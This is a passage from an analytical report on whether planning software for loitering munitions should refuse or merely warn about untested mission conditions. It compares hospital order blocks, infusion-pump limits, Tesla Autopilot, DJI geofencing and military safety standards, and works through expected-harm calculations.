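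To test the order of the goals, a person plays the part of the vehicle. The program announces a goal, the person says whether it succeeded, and the program moves to the next one. The five goals allow only 18 sequences of answers, so a tester can try them all in an afternoon. After that, according to Brutzman and colleagues, a mission specialist can reasonably accept legal responsibility for errors in the order.

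This works only if the flow chart is small and has no loops. A loitering munition easily creates a loop. When the Harpy loses a radar signal and goes back to circling, it may repeat the same two steps many times, so the number of possible sequences has no fixed limit. Brutzman and colleagues (2022) allow loops if a time limit guarantees that the mission ends.

The researchers then added constraints to the goals. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, give no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions as examples. In the 2013 version, the program checks before each goal whether the vehicle can carry it out ethically, and a "no" counts as a failure of the goal. Later versions treat a constraint breach as a third outcome, separate from success and failure, so an order can send a vehicle home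 after a breach but on to the next area after an unsuccessful search.

Every constraint needs a yes-or-no answer, which may come from a person, a simulation or the vehicle's sensors. A light limit at 17:05 is easy to check this way, but the visibility in the valley is unknown, so the order would have to treat "unknown" as "no" or refer the question to a person.

### What the researchers demonstrated

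The school's experience at sea supports the use of simple flow charts. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) recount in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* that their first vehicle, Phoenix, chose its actions in the 1990s by reasoning from rules. It worked in sea trials, but the team concluded that nobody can, in general, prove such a mission correct. Its successor, Aries, followed a fixed set of steps, and by going through every possible outcome the team proved that its missions were correctly programmed. Neither vehicle had ethical constraints in its software.

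The work on constraints has mostly taken place in simulation. The 2020 report describes four naval missions: recovering a sailor overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship from pirates, and responding to a hospital ship that an enemy has made to look like a warship. By then the researchers had run an eight-phase version of the sailor mission interactively, with simulated vehicles. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* web page, Jon Cefalu presented a Python program in December 2020 that tests all the variations of a mission and detects loops.

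The researchers also check whether a mission suits a particular vehicle. In the 2022 version, the records list the goals the vehicle can complete and the constraints for which it can detect an imminent breach. If the order contains any other constraint, the mission is invalid for that vehicle. This check would catch an order to stop at dusk if the munition had neither a light sensor nor a clock.

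The check would not catch an order that omits any mention of dusk. The published queries list the goals and their branches, find the first goal, and look for loops. The Naval Postgraduate School has left it to future queries to confirm that a mission contains all the constraints it needs. An envelope file could help because it lists the limits on light, terrain and visibility that every order for the munition should contain.

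### Why a correct order can still hit the wrong vehicle

In the interactive tests, a person answers the program's questions, such as whether the search has found an armoured vehicle, and the program takes the answers as true. In the valley, the answers come from the recogniser. If it labels a lorry as an armoured vehicle, the munition correctly follows the "yes" branch of a fully tested order and destroys the lorry.

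Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the robot interpreting its situation well enough to notice when it is about to break a constraint. The records of what a vehicle can recognise have the same weakness, because somebody has to enter them, and a plain "yes" leaves out light and terrain. "This munition can recognise armoured vehicles" may be true over open snow at 16:45 and false an hour later. The plan check could supply this detail by replacing the "yes" with a lookup in the envelope file.

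The outcome of the hospital ship mission depends on how the unmanned vehicles identify their target. An enemy hides a transmitter on the ship to imitate a warship's signals. In one version of the order, the vehicles attack as soon as they detect the signals. In the other, they compare the signals with other information, and a person must confirm the identification and authorise any lethal force, which prevents the attack. The researchers wrote both orders as missions in the same format, and a complete test of the first would confirm that it does what its designers specified, even though it leads to an attack on a hospital ship.

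A munition without a data link cannot get that confirmation. The setting is also harder. In 2013 the researchers argued that their approach suited the underwater environment partly because it contains few civilians, whereas a valley with a road may be full of civilian lorries.

Complete testing can still help with recognition errors if the testers deliberately enter wrong identifications. They could enter "armoured vehicle" when the simulated object is a lorry, then see whether any later step would stop the attack. In a simple order, none would. The planner could add a second look from another direction. This would cut a 1% error rate to 0.01% if the two looks failed independently, but they probably would not, since a warm engine that misleads the recogniser from one side may well mislead it from the other.

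## Refusals and warnings compared in medicine, driving and drones

No maker or armed force has described a planning tool that compares a plan with the recogniser's tests, so evidence on how people respond to refusals and warnings has to come from other fields. Hospitals have compared the two most carefully, once in a randomised trial. Tesla and the drone maker DJI have also had to choose between refusing and warning, on a larger scale, but the effects have been measured less.

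### A block on two drugs

Patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to suffer bleeding. Hospital ordering software can warn about the combination, but it produces so many warnings that doctors learn to ignore them. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested software that blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop".

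The trial covered 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the researchers randomly assigned half of them to the block. When one of these clinicians ordered the second drug, a pop-up reported the interaction and the order did not go through. The clinician could get past the block by entering the prevention of one type of pneumonia as the reason, or by phoning a pharmacist. For the other half, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, as was usual at the hospitals.

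The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The block succeeded after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The ten-minute window may overstate the block's effect, because a pharmacist could take longer than that to call, and a blocked clinician who reordered after eleven minutes would still count as a success. The trial compared the block with a phone call, so it does not show how much better a block works than an on-screen warning.

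The block delayed needed drugs for four patients, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The ethics board stopped the trial after six months, a few weeks before its planned end, and the hospitals abandoned the block, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, although Strom told HealthExec that the block had "later caused harm". These four false refusals happened even though clinicians had two ways to get past the block.

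By a rough calculation, 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded at the control group's success rate. With the block, 111 succeeded. The extra 85 amount to about 21 changed prescriptions for each delayed patient, so the block did more good than harm only if the average delay was less than 21 times as bad as the average prescription it prevented. With only four delays, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 80. Some of the prevented prescriptions would also have been correct. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

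The ethics board at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so certain to work that withholding it from patients in the control group would be unethical. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers monitor patients for harm. Without that monitoring, the hospitals might have seen a fourfold improvement in prescribing and never connected the four delays with the block.

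An army that introduced hard refusals would need similar monitoring, but false refusals would be much harder to spot. Hospital staff can see that an antibiotic has been delayed because the patient is still on the ward and has a chart. If the software blocks the snow mission, the armoured vehicles reach the bridge, and nobody learns whether the recogniser would have found them. Delays also matter more. In the valley example, a delay of 20 minutes left too little light for one full sweep, so a deliberately inconvenient override could end the mission just as an absolute refusal would.

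The two fields also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. In the trial, a bleed or a delay would harm the same patient, so the clinician had reason to care about both. In the valley, a wrong attack kills a lorry driver, whereas a false refusal endangers the commander's own troops. Planners may therefore see false refusals as the worse mistake and resist a block more strongly than doctors did.

### Later studies of blocking alerts

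Researchers at Yale later reviewed 32 articles on blocking alerts in hospital software. They counted an alert as a block if it prevented the action entirely or let the user proceed only with a third party's permission. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, four of the studies directly compared blocks with warnings, and three of them favoured the block. In the fourth, which concerned renewing orders for physical restraints, both kinds of alert improved renewal and neither did better. The review is good evidence that blocks change behaviour more than warnings do, but poor evidence about which is safer, because no study compared how often each led to harm.

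More recently, a 652-bed hospital in New York State tried first a warning and then a block on tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that causes diarrhoea in hospital patients. Laxatives also cause diarrhoea, and of 89 patients who tested positive for the bacterium, 35 had taken a laxative in the previous 48 hours. *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital first warned doctors not to order the test for patients on laxatives. For six months, a physician also contacted everyone who ignored the warning and asked them to cancel the test, but the hospital's standardised infection rate did not change. The rate fell after the hospital blocked the test for these patients.

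The hospital was not running a randomised trial, so other changes over the three years may have contributed to the block's apparent success. The measure also favours a block. American hospitals have to report new positive tests, so a hospital can lower its reported rate by testing less, even if just as many patients are ill. Testing fell during the project while the share of positive results stayed stable, which suggests that the tests doctors no longer ordered would have been positive about as often as the rest. Some of those positives may have been real infections.

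An army could make the same mistake if it introduced hard refusals and then counted only the total number of wrong attacks. That number would probably fall simply because crews launched fewer munitions. The army would have to count wrong attacks per launch, and separately count the missions it gave up.

People also try to get around blocks. Ten studies in the Yale review covered users' experience, and three of them found poor acceptance. In one hospital, doctors stopped using a form for chemotherapy notes because it contained a block. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In a third, many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this left contradictory records.

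False data would be the most dangerous of these workarounds in mission planning. Suppose a planner who knows that the software refuses snow enters "grass" for the valley floor. The plan passes, the crew launches, and the records show a mission within the validated conditions. If the software had only warned about snow, the planner would have had no reason to lie, and the commander could have seen that the plan included snow. Taking terrain from maps and recent pictures, as in the valley example, removes the temptation to lie about terrain, but planners may still control the start time or target class.

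AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds*, which summarises advice from 2023, recommends reducing workarounds by involving doctors and pharmacists in decisions about blocks. The Yale team found something similar. Where staff accepted blocks, the researchers tended to credit user involvement, repeated redesign and quick responses to complaints, and in one case the rarity of the blocks. Mission planners could be involved in the same way, although they may have less time to comment on software during a campaign.

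Warnings can also do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all alerts improved prescribing. But after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, infections at the surgical site rose. The alert's advice may have been wrong for those patients. A planning tool's warning could likewise backfire if it led staff to choose another weapon that did more harm.

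### Pump limits that nurses can and cannot override

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, are more like a plan check because they compare the entered numbers with stored limits before starting. A hospital loads each pump with a drug library with two kinds of limit. If a nurse programs a dose beyond a soft limit, the pump gives a warning that the nurse can override. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse changes the settings or stops using the library. Many pumps also warn about a large change from the current rate.

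*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020, all with a single type of pump. All seven researchers work for Baxter, which makes pumps. The results for the three kinds of alert were as follows:

| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions with the library | Share overridden | Share of all changes to settings after an alert |
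|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

Hard limits caused fewer than one alert in twelve but about two thirds of the changes to settings. The comparison is partly circular, because Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit alert as a change. Their count could include cases where a nurse left the drug library and entered the same dose by hand. Their data do not show how many of the original settings were mistakes, or how many would have hurt a patient.

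The override rates are just as easy to misread. Suppose nurses receive 1,000 soft-limit warnings, of which 70 concern real errors, and override 930. If they correct exactly the 70 errors, none of those errors reaches a patient. If they override at random, about 65 of the 70 do. The override rate is 93% in both cases. An army that found its planners overriding 93% of warnings would likewise have to look at individual plans to learn whether the overrides were justified.

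*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 370,000 starts of continuous infusions over three years in a neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati. The pumps stopped 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some at 7 to 29 times the permitted dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of these stops by hand and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses seemed to have entered a high rate to fill the tubing in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour. With so few cases reviewed, the true share of real discrepancies could be anywhere from about half to nine tenths.

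Nurses overrode 79% of the warnings about soft maximums, but the override count doesn't measure the warnings' benefit. Nurses cancelled or changed 2,093 infusions after these warnings, 13 times as many as the hard maximums stopped. These included many milder overdoses, while the hard maximums stopped the most extreme ones.

The warnings also came in clusters. Of the infusions that set off an alert, 17% set off between 4 and 34. In one month, a single patient accounted for three quarters of all alerts in the unit. Patients with many alerts often needed much higher doses than usual, most commonly near the end of life, and each restart could set off the same warning again. The share of alerts that nurses overrode rose from 71% in 2014 to 76% in 2016, although the limits and hospital policy had not changed significantly. Melton and colleagues suggest that nurses became slightly desensitised,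 but they call for a longer study because the change was small.

A brigade that spent January in a snowy valley would have the same experience. Every plan would trigger the same snow warning, and by February few planners would read it, even if it also mentioned a village. The software could reduce the problem by reporting the snow once and showing anything new in a separate message.

Cincinnati's nurses ran 13% of infusions in the pump's basic mode, which skips the dose limits. The rate was 4% in the Baxter data and 27% in one hospital's data. Melton and colleagues asked the Cincinnati nurses why they used basic mode and learned that the pump's library listed too few of the intravenous fluids in use. Planners would have a similar motive to avoid the planning software if its envelope file had no entry for ground that their unit crosses every week. They could use an older program that could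 still write a mission file, as the nurses used basic mode.

Pump limits have an advantage over limits on a recogniser because they catch obvious mistakes. A dose 29 times the maximum is almost certainly an error, and the researchers found misplaced decimal points and confusion between two drugs. Planning software can catch comparable errors, such as a search area in the wrong country. But a planner who enters a mission in snow at dusk usually knows about the snow and wants the mission anyway. The software can detect only that nobody has tested that combination. The success of hard limits against typing errors is therefore little evidence of how well they would work against deliberate choices.

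### Driver assistance outside its intended roads

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. In 2019 a Tesla was in a fatal collision with a lorry in Delray Beach, Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, mainly blamed the lorry driver. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) explains that the board also found Tesla had not designed Autopilot for such a road. The driver could still use Autopilot there, even though the five-mile stretch had about 34 intersections and private driveways where vehicles could join the traffic.

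In a report on an earlier crash, the board had already recommended that industry and government tighten restrictions on the use of such systems. According to Fortune (2019), the board considered the other carmakers' response acceptable two years later, but Tesla had never replied. The board can only recommend changes, so when Tesla did not respond, its cars stayed as they were.

The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has more power. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators describe an analysis of 956 reported crashes. They set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off or the other vehicle was at fault. The remaining 467 followed three patterns:

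- In 211 crashes, the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to.
- In 145, it left the road where grip was poor, for instance on a wet surface.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the steering.

The investigators concluded that Autopilot led drivers to trust it, while its controls did too little to ensure that they paid attention and used it properly. They identified at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable driver misuse apparently contributed. The crashes on slippery roads are most like the snow mission, because Tesla recommended against using Autopilot in those conditions. A limit that appears only in a manual is even weaker than an advisory warning, since the user may not think of it when deciding whether to use the system.

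In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists five remedies. One addressed drivers' ability to switch on Autopilot away from highways. Tesla still allowed this, but made the checks on drivers' attention stricter as the car approached traffic controls on such roads. The recall added one refusal, which depends on the driver's conduct rather than the road. Drivers who repeatedly let their attention lapse lose Autopilot for a week.

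NHTSA soon doubted that this was enough. By early May 2024 it had counted 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, and all three patterns appeared among them. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. Another remedy was a simpler way to switch on Autopilot, meant to reduce confusion about whether it was steering. This option was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change the setting on the road. The new inquiry also covers use in environments for which Tesla did not design the system, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

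The 20 crashes do not show whether the recall reduced the danger, because that also depends on how far the cars drove, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy. By July 2025 Tesla had updated 2,002,587 of the 2,031,220 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

General Motors' Super Cruise, by contrast, allows hands-free driving only on roads the company has mapped. This is a hard refusal based on location, much like a planning tool that rejects a search area over a village. A simple comparison of crash rates with Autopilot would unfairly favour Super Cruise, because the mapped roads are mostly highways with few junctions. A fair test would compare the two systems on the same roads, then separately count Autopilot's crashes on roads where Super Cruise would not switch on.

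A map also cannot show whether there is fog. From October 2024 to March 2026, NHTSA investigated a different Tesla system, Full Self-Driving, after collisions in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect that the system's performance had degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. A plan check cannot detect changes after launch either, so the weapon would need its own onboard limits.

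Refusal is easier to justify in driving than in weapons. If Super Cruise will not switch on, the driver steers by hand and arrives at about the same time, so a false refusal does little harm. A commander whose munition is blocked may have no other way to reach the bridge in time. However, attention checks also suit driving better. Tesla could rely on them because a driver can take over at any moment, but nobody can take over a munition without a data link, and checking the planner's attention before launch would not help if the recogniser picked the wrong vehicle an hour later.

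Crashes are also comparatively easy to count because they leave a damaged car, a police report and often vehicle data. Even so, some of the crashes that NHTSA set aside lacked enough data to assess. A loitering munition destroys itself and much of the evidence, often in enemy-held territory.

### Drones that no longer refuse

DJI, the Chinese drone maker, moved from refusals to warnings. Its geofencing system, introduced in 2013, compared the drone's GPS position with a map of no-fly zones. Fortune (2015) reported that the drone would warn the user near a restricted area and refuse to enter it. DJI was then working with an airspace data supplier to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events. A drone had recently crashed into the stands at the US Open tennis tournament.

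On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its own zones in the United States with official Federal Aviation Administration data. Former no-fly zones now appear as "Enhanced Warning Zones", as DJI (2025) announced. The pilot gets an alert in the app and can bypass it, according to The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025).

DJI justified the change in its announcement, which Drone News Africa's *Latest DJI update ditches geofencing restrictions in the US* quotes, by saying that it put control "back in the hands of the drone operators", who bear the final responsibility under the rules. It also pointed to Remote ID, a system through which drones broadcast their identity so that the authorities can trace them. When critics objected, DJI replied that it had created the geofence voluntarily when drones were new and rules were sparse, and that the geofence was for education, not enforcement.

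Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, was among the critics. NTD's *Chinese Dronemaker DJI Drops Geofencing Function in US* quotes his remark that the company had removed the feature almost exactly ten years after a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn, the kind of incident the feature automatically impeded. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) points out that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones under 250 grams, so for these the change removed the block without leaving a reliable way to trace the pilot.

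Engadget gave the example of a small DJI drone that hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles the week before the update, damaging its wing and putting it out of service for a time. The collision shows how much harm a small drone can do, but it happened too early to be evidence that replacing refusals with warnings caused more accidents. If anything, it suggests that the old geofence had gaps.

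Incident figures from the months since would be hard to interpret, because DJI changed most of its drones in the United States at the same time and left no comparison group. Europe would allow a better test because DJI made the change there in stages. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reports that several countries, including the United Kingdom, Belgium, France and Germany, switched in January 2024. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June 2024, and the remaining EU countries were due in January 2025. Researchers could compare incursions during 2024 in countries that had switched with those in countries that had not, provided the authorities recorded them in the same way.

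DJI's argument about responsibility would appeal to a military commander, because American policy makes commanders responsible for using autonomous weapons consistently with their testing, and a warning leaves that decision with them. But drone pilots who enter restricted airspace break a published rule, and the authorities may trace and fine them. A planner who ignores a warning about snow at dusk may be acting lawfully, and any harm would fall on people who never hear of the warning.

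The case also shows how easily a manufacturer can remove a refusal. DJI had no legal duty to keep the geofence and removed it with an app update. An army that relies on the maker's software to refuse dangerous plans would need a contract that requires the maker to keep the refusals, just as NSPM-11 requires government approval for material changes to the AI systems the government depends on.

### What changes when there is an enemy

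None of these systems faced a determined opponent. An infection does not adapt to a hospital's ordering rules, and most restricted drone zones exist to stop careless pilots, although some pilots do want to break the rules. An enemy who learns what the planning software refuses, however, can exploit those refusals.

In the valley example, the repaired plan covered 29% of the armoured vehicles' possible arrival times. If the enemy knew that the software refuses searches after 17:05, they would drive through at 17:30, and the coverage would drop to zero. They could learn the cutoff from a stolen envelope file or by noticing that attacks always stop before dusk.

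A warning would leave the commander free to surprise the enemy, but the enemy could exploit that freedom too. If they knew that the recogniser confuses lorries with armour after dark, they could move their armour among civilian lorries at night, and the munition might hit a lorry instead. A refusal would protect the lorry drivers in this case but would let the armour through.

| | Hospital orders and pumps | Driver assistance | Civilian drones | Weapons planning |
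|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | None | None | Sometimes a pilot who ignores the rules | An enemy who may learn the limits |
| Time pressure | Sometimes severe | Little, since the driver can steer by hand | Usually little | Often severe |
| Cost of a false refusal | Delayed treatment | Less convenience | A cancelled or delayed flight | A lost target, danger to troops or a worse weapon |
| Who suffers if a bad choice goes ahead | The patient | People in the car and on the road | People in aircraft and on the ground | People near the target, including civilians |
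| How others learn of it | Patient records | Crash reports and vehicle data | Collisions and sightings | Sometimes not at all |

The bottom row affects how an army would judge its own warnings. Suppose planners override 500 warnings in a year, five of those missions end in attacks on civilian lorries, and the army has a 10% chance of learning of each wrong attack. The chance that it learns of none is 0.9^5, or 59%. It could then conclude from 500 overrides with no known errors that the warnings were too cautious.

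## Deciding what to refuse and who may override

The hospital blocks, pump limits and drone warnings differed in how hard they were to get past, and planning software for weapons can vary in the same way. The software could respond to the snow mission in at least five ways.

| Response | What happens to the snow mission | What could still stop a bad launch |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | The software writes the mission file and records the breach | Nothing before launch |
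| Advisory warning | The planner reads that nobody has tested snow at dusk, and clicks to continue | The planner's attention |
| Typed acknowledgement | The planner types a reason and a name to get the file | The planner's attention, and reluctance to sign |
| Second person's approval | The file stays locked until someone else with authority agrees | The judgement of a person who did not write the plan |
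| Refusal without override | The planner has to change the plan or the weapon | The software, if its limits are right |

The last two are both hard refusals, and they differ in whether an override exists.

The same program can offer several of these responses. *Action on Violation*, a help page for a military training simulator, describes a setting that lets the instructor allow artillery fire into no-fire zones, disallow it or have the software prompt for a decision each time. A real planning tool could have such a setting for every limit, but then anyone with access to the settings could turn a refusal into a warning.

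The US Department of Defense's guide to unmanned systems, *UxS Precepts 2021* (2021), recommends that programme offices document the environments and scenarios for which they designed a system, and that operators be warned when they are using it outside them. The guide also describes a stronger safeguard than a warning, the "deterministic checkpoint". This is a simple piece of software that testers can fully verify, placed after more complicated software that they cannot. It compares the complicated software's plan with fixed bounds, such as a time limit or an area, and then either authorises the plan or passes it to a person for a go/no-go decision. The guide describes checking plans made by machines, but the same checkpoint would work on plans made by people.

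Another precept in the guide is that an unmanned system must not subvert authorised human command. This does not rule out hard refusals. The guide's explanation concerns vehicles that resist an operator who wants to take back control, and a limit that a responsible official set in advance is also a human command.

### Refusals in the American safety standard

American weapons programmes use the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, to find and reduce hazards. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) dates the standard's latest change to September 2023. Slides from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (2024) show that officials were then considering whether to keep the standard and publish a revised version.

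The standard ranks safety measures from most to least effective. The examples on the right apply this ranking to the danger that the munition mistakes a lorry for an armoured vehicle.

| Rank | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design without the hazard | Use a radar-seeking weapon, which ignores lorries |
| 2 | Alter the design to reduce the risk | Retrain the recogniser on lorries in snow at dusk |
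| 3 | Add engineered features or devices | Refuse the plan |
| 4 | Add warning devices | Warn the planner |
| 5 | Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Forbid snow at dusk in the manual |

A hard refusal belongs in the third row because the standard describes engineered features as actively interrupting the chain of events that leads to an accident, whereas a warning does so only if somebody acts on it. For hazards that could kill or seriously injure, programmes should avoid relying on the fifth row alone. Older guidance was stricter. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence* (2018), which draws on a 2000 Air Force handbook, rules out any warning, caution or other written advisory as the only protection against the two worst classes of hazard, unless the programme has a waiver. Under that wording, a planning tool that only warned about lorries would probably have needed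 a waiver.

The standard also determines who has to accept the remaining risk. A hazard that could cause a single death is "catastrophic", the worst of four severity levels. The risk is serious or high if the hazard's probability is above the "improbable" level, which generally means less than one in a million. The repaired valley plan had a 4.1% chance of picking out a false target, so its risk would be serious or high even though it passed the plan check. A designated authority has to accept such a risk before the programme exposes anyone to it, and a user representative at an equal level has to agree.

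These officials decide about the weapon, or about an event such as its fielding, not about each mission. If they accepted the risk based on the tests in the envelope file, a planner who sends the munition into untested conditions, such as snow at dusk, adds a risk that none of them considered. That is a good argument for requiring more than a click to override the software's refusal.

But the standard's risk matrix covers only deaths, injuries and damage that the weapon might cause. If soldiers die at the bridge because the munition stayed in its canister, their deaths count only under a general allowance for cost, schedule and performance.

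### When refusing does less harm than warning

Suppose planners submit a batch of plans that break a limit. If the software warns them, they withdraw some plans and fly the rest. If it refuses without an override, they fly none. The withdrawn plans turn out the same under both policies, so the comparison depends only on the plans that people would fly despite the warning. Let *B* be the average benefit of flying one of these, *p* the chance that it ends in a wrong attack, and *H* the harm of a wrong attack. Refusal is better if

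p × H > B

If the benefit is 1 and the harm of a wrong attack is 30, a 5% chance of a wrong attack gives an expected harm of 1.5. This exceeds the benefit, so the software should refuse. A 2% chance gives an expected harm of 0.6, so the software should warn. Refusing and warning are equally good when the chance is 1/30, or about 3.3%.

The benefit is how much better the mission is than the next-best option. It is small if the crew can wait for morning and large if nothing else can stop the armour. At a benefit of 3, the tipping point rises to 10%. The ratio of 30 to 1 is someone's judgement of how many lost missions are as bad as one dead lorry driver, so no test report contains it. A favourable result from this calculation does not make an attack lawful.

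Much depends on how well planners choose which warnings to heed. Suppose 100 plans break a limit. Of these, 20 are dangerous, each with a 20% chance of a wrong attack, and the other 80 are fairly safe, each with a 1% chance.

| Policy and response | Plans flown | Benefit | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning; planners withdraw all 20 dangerous plans | 80 | 80 | 24 | +56 |
| Warning; planners withdraw 10 of them | 90 | 90 | 84 | +6 |
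| Warning; planners fly everything | 100 | 100 | 144 | −44 |
| Refusal without override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The warning does better than the refusal only if planners recognise at least nine of the 20 dangerous plans. If the software can detect those plans itself, perhaps because a busy road crosses the search area, it can refuse them and warn about the rest. This achieves the best result in the table without relying on anyone to be alert.

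The rule's weak point is *p*, which nobody has measured for an untested combination. Showing that *p* is below 3.3% would take about 90 realistic trial missions without a wrong attack. Until someone flies those missions, whoever configures the software has to guess *p* and should record the guess where others can dispute it.

The rule also applies to plans inside the limits. At 4.1%, the repaired valley plan is worth flying only if its benefit is above 1.23. The plan check cannot determine whether it is, so the commander must still decide whether the attack is worth the risk after a plan passes.

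### What delay and appeals change

Allowing overrides lets planners appeal a refusal. Suppose a reviewer approves 70 of the 80 safer plans and two of the 20 dangerous ones, and the delay reduces each mission's benefit by 30%. The 72 approved missions then have a total benefit of 50.4 and an expected harm of 33, for a net gain of about 17. This is better than refusing everything and much better than a warning that everyone ignores, but worse than a warning that planners heed.

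If the wait removes 70% of the benefit, the same approvals produce a net loss of about 11, and the army would have done better with no appeals. Delay reduces the benefit but not the danger, so the tipping point falls to 1% and even the safer plans only break even. Reviewers therefore have to judge the mission as it will be at launch, using a fresh plan check.

Someone has to decide in advance what happens if the reviewer does not answer. Treating silence as consent would mean the appeal only warns the unit and delays it, while treating silence as refusal would let an enemy block overrides by jamming the unit's radios. The least bad solution is probably to name a deputy, present with the unit, who can decide when the reviewer does not answer.

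### Haste, habit and mistakes that nobody sees

The best case for letting the software refuse a mission starts with the planner's lack of time. Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that training can speed up gut reactions, including ethical ones, but that reflective reasoning cannot be sped up in the same way. A planner with four minutes to launch cannot think through how a recogniser might behave in snow. The people who wrote the limits had weeks to do so, and they had the test results.

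The nurses' response to pump warnings suggests that habit makes this worse. People also learn which warnings matter from what happens when they ignore them. Planners often get less of this feedback than nurses, because a nurse may see the patient get worse, while a planner often sees nothing after the munition is launched.

Those who favour allowing overrides have answers to all three points. The people who wrote the limits never saw this valley, while the planner may know that the road has been closed since Tuesday. Better design can make warnings rarer and more specific, and false refusals are just as hard to see. The last reply is weaker than it looks, because a wrong attack can't be reversed, while testers can check a refusal by flying the recogniser over the valley later to see what it would have done.

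### Untested conditions, a watching enemy and heavier weapons

The rule requires the commander to be confident that the recogniser works in snow at dusk, although opponents of refusal can fairly object that "untested" does not mean "unsafe". Suppose the chance of a wrong attack is 1% if the recogniser works in those conditions and 20% if it does not. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 30, flying is worthwhile only if the commander is at least 88% sure that it works. It is hard to see how the commander could be that sure without a test.

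The objection is much stronger in an empty valley, where *H* is small and even a poor recogniser may be worth trying. Limits that don't depend on who is nearby will therefore produce many pointless refusals.

A second objection is that the enemy can exploit any limit they know about, for example by moving after 17:05. Keeping the envelope file secret helps for a while. Letting a commander override the refusal now and then helps more, because the enemy can then no longer rely on it. This is a reason to allow overrides for limits on light and weather. It is hardly a reason to allow them when the planning software refuses to load the wrong recogniser software, because the enemy cannot exploit that refusal.

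The objection about other weapons is the most serious. If the software refuses the munition, the crew may call for artillery, which cannot tell a lorry from a tank. Suppose half of the refused crews do so, and shelling brings the same benefit of 1 with a 20% chance of the same harm. Each of those attacks has a net value of 1 − 6 = −5, which averages −2.5 per refused plan. Flying the munition with a 5% chance of a wrong attack would have had a net value of −0.5, so the refusal, which seemed right under the simple rule, makes the expected loss five times larger.

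Supporters of refusal can reply that this is a reason to check the artillery as well, and that strictly checking the more careful weapon makes little sense if the cruder one has no check. Artillery has checks, but they concern where the shells go and what they might hit on the way. The planning software should at least show the commander the risks of each alternative.

### Artillery software and gun sectors

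The US Army and Marine Corps use the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) software to coordinate artillery, rockets and other fire support. In *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, Hughes (1995) describes how developers intended it to work. In his example, an intelligence unit reports an enemy missile launcher. The software checks the launcher against the list of priority targets, picks a weapon and looks for conflicts with restrictive fire measures, which are areas or corridors where fire needs coordination. The chosen weapon's path crosses an air corridor that liaison officers at the air operations centre entered earlier.

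The operator now sees an amber warning. Pressing "OK" sends a request to the liaison officers, who approve or deny it on their own screen, and only approved missions go to the firing unit. In this report's terms, the warning is a hard refusal that only the people who own the restriction can override. Later versions added more checks. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, reported an update that uses position data from friendly units to prevent attacks on them.

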